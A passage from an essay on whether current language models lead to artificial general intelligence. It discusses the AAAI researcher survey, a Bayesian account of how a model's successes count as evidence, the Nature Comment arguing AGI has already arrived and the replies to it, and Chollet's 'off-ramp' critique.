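People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) to settle this question. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, a panel of 24 researchers wrote a report on the field and collected the views of 475 others (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

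This answer is about whether extending current approaches would be enough. A respondent who thought that transformers would be nine tenths of an AGI, with one new idea still missing, could have ticked "very unlikely". Many respondents do seem to have expected a mixture. Over 60% thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, using explicit rules and symbols as the General Problem Solver did, which leaves room for a neural network in the rest. In its chapter on robots, AAAI (2025) suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for an agent with human-level performance across many tasks.

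The 76% is also an imperfect measure of expert opinion. Two thirds of those surveyed worked in universities, while companies build the leading models. Respondents chose which themes to answer, and only 31% answered on robots and 36% on hype. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the figure comes from about 150 to 170 people, probably those with the strongest views. The first reasoning models were also only months old when the survey ran. A respondent could now point out that reinforcement learning was a new approach rather than more scaling of the old one, and so accept everything that has happened since without changing her answer.

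Many of the best-known positions turn out to be compatible once it is clear which relation each one concerns.

| Who | Claim | What it implies about the relation to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Nando de Freitas, on Gato | The rest is a matter of scale | Sufficient if extended |
| Most AAAI respondents | Scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | Not sufficient, but possibly a component |
| Yann LeCun | Text alone won't lead to human-level intelligence | Language models are not sufficient, though his own systems use transformers |
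| Richard Sutton | Language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence | Not sufficient, and his new laboratory is starting from other principles |
| Scott Alexander, in 2019 | GPT-2 is a step toward general intelligence | Not a dead end |
| François Chollet, in 2024 | Language models are an "off-ramp" | A dead end |

Alexander and most of the AAAI respondents could both be right. De Freitas and Chollet could not.

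### When a success is evidence

Dreyfus was right that a success doesn't prove there is a path to the goal, but it can change how likely it is that one exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the present path leads to AGI, and a model then does something impressive. How much she should revise that estimate depends on how likely the result was if the path leads to AGI and how likely it was if it doesn't.

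Say the chances were 80% and 20%, and imagine 100 cases like hers. In 30 of them the path leads to AGI, and the result appears in 24 of those. In the other 70 it doesn't, and the result appears in 14. The result therefore appears 38 times, and in 24 of these cases, or 63%, the path leads to AGI. The general rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the path leads to AGI ÷ chance if it doesn't)

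Here the old odds are 30 to 70 and the ratio is 4, so the new odds are 120 to 70, which is again 63%. If the chance of the result is 80% either way, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 30%. The ratio is also 1 for the monkey, which was going to climb the tree whether or not trees lead to the moon, so its climb is no evidence that they do. The same calculation applies to failures. With chances of 80% and 20%, a failure would have lowered her estimate from 30% to about 10%.

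The ratio is easiest to judge when sceptics have said in advance what the machine won't be able to do. Dreyfus and Mitchell both named common sense as the obstacle that keeps stopping AI. Gary Marcus expected the GPT approach to keep failing simple questions about cookies and trophies, but later models answered most of them. By the sceptics' own account, that result was less likely if the approach didn't lead toward general intelligence, so it should have made them somewhat more confident that it does.

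Several successes also add less evidence than the same number of independent results would. Two independent results, each with a ratio of 4, would raise a 30% probability to 87%. But a model that does well on one exam usually does well on the next, so a second exam result adds little evidence. Training for a particular test lowers the ratio further, because it could produce a good score on either kind of path.

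The calculation so far has treated "leads to AGI" as one possibility, but separating the three relations changes what we can conclude from a result. The figures below are invented and apply to a result such as learning a set of unfamiliar games as quickly as people do.

| Relation to AGI | Estimate before | Chance of the result | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient if extended | 20% | 60% | 33% |
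| A component | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| A dead end | 40% | 10% | 11% |

The result makes a dead end much less likely, but it does little to settle whether present methods are sufficient or a component is missing, because it would probably have occurred in either case. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is roughly this kind of evidence, though people will disagree about the exact numbers. To show that present methods are sufficient, a model would have to do something that supposedly requires the missing component. For example, it could learn as much from 100 million words as a thirteen-year-old does, with no new training method.

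### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) make the boldest positive case by academics. They work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and they conclude that current language models already are AGI. If they are right, the question of whether these models lead to AGI is already settled.

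One argument, which Erika Johnson described for the University of California, defines general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The definition leaves out requirements that no individual person meets, such as being perfect, covering every subject, or exceeding human ability. It also doesn't require a system to work as the human brain does. The argument relies on three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence rather than a single decisive test.

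- The *Turing-test tier* requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.
- The *expert tier* requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The *superhuman tier* requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

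Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the expert tier. They don't require the superhuman tier because hardly any people reach it.

Chen and colleagues see no reason to judge a machine's intelligence differently from a person's. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that with other people "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside anyone's head. This is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever best accounts for the evidence. If a student solves problem after problem in several subjects, the best explanation is that she is intelligent.

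They answer several objections by describing an intelligent being that lacks the supposed requirement. A body can't be essential, because Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people would call an alien who communicated only by radio intelligent. Having one's own goals can't be essential either, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Slow learning doesn't rule out intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one.

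### Replies to Chen and colleagues

The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered in the comments on Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. In his example, a quick look in a grocery shop is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making objects that look like apples. Engineers have spent years making machines whose output resembles that of intelligent people, so such output is weaker evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a person.

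In terms of the earlier calculation, Maudlin is saying that the ratio is lower for machines, and he is right. If a student wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, the only other explanation is usually that she cheated. A model might have won because its developers trained it on a huge number of similar problems. But the ratio can still be well above 1, and it rises when the problems are new.

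Maudlin goes further and argues that a large enough table of stored answers could give the same output with no intelligence. He also thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system with this output need not be larger than the universe. This second point assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. Experiments have also found that some small transformers use methods that work on new problems, which a table of stored answers can't solve.

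Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that the case for intelligence in humans differs from the case for it in language models. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so we have to explain that behaviour by intelligence. Language models work by a known principle, the statistical prediction of tokens, which Vannacci considers a sufficient explanation of what they do. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

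A standard that discounts behavior because a mechanism produces it would rule out every machine, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. By the same standard, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. "It predicts tokens" also doesn't explain much, because it describes GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra equally well, though only Astra can prove theorems. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* Comment with three others, admits that "we do not understand why we were successful".

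Two other replies on Daily Nous are harder to answer. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as biased toward humans. An alien we knew only by radio might be intelligent but not meet the standard of doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, if some of those involve controlling a body. Will Conner made a similar point about goals. Critics who ask for autonomy usually mean that a general intelligence must carry its knowledge into new situations, form new goals there and adapt as it pursues them. An oracle might be intelligent without doing any of this, so the example doesn't show that *general* intelligence is possible without it.

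The example of the chess masters raises the same difficulty. They are equally good at chess, but if both took up shogi, most people would expect the one who had needed only a year to do better. Chen and colleagues make a fairly strong case on breadth and performance, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, which their case doesn't address. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Comment, reaches a similar view for a different reason. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the title's question is "yes in a sense" and no in another.

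The informal definition is also harder to meet than the tiers are. Nine months after the Comment appeared, Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Most individuals would fail at even more of them, since few people can both animate a film and design a building, but the clients who ordered the projects could find someone to do each one. Current models can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" if the comparison is with one typical person doing short, well-defined tasks, but not yet if the tasks include the longer work that people do in the fields they know best.

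### Chollet's off-ramp

François Chollet took almost the opposite position in June 2024, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models were an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He thought OpenAI had delayed AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because its success had led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best research and because language models had drawn money and people away from every other idea.

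This combines the claim that language models are a dead end with the claim that they have diverted effort from better routes. The second claim could be true even if language models are a necessary component of general intelligence. An aircraft industry that built only wings for ten years would lose time, even though aircraft need wings.

Chollet soon qualified the first claim. In December 2024, after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his original puzzles, he wrote that it could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, which earlier GPT models could not do. He did not regard o3 as AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation has been similarly cautious about Astra. His criticism has held up for language models that answer without intermediate reasoning. But the reasoning models are language models with further training, so the approach he called an off-ramp produced the ability he had said was missing.

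His own work also uses neural networks as a component. Ndea, a company he co-founded in 2025, is developing program synthesis, in which a system writes a short program for each new problem. A neural network guides the search because there are far too many possible programs to try every one.

The AAAI report gives some support to the claim about diverted effort. In its chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which Brooks chaired, 74% of respondents agreed that hype was driving the direction of AI research. Only about a third of those surveyed answered this part, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to answer. Their answers also can't show that the neglected ideas would have worked better.

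No one can observe what researchers would have discovered since 2020 if GPT-3 had failed. The money that went into language models also paid for chips, data centres and training methods that other approaches can use. LeCun and Sutton have both started laboratories to pursue alternatives. If one of these alternatives overtakes language models using ideas available in 2020, Chollet's estimate of the delay will look much more plausible. But if the winning system contains a pretrained transformer, the years spent on language models will have been at least partly necessary.
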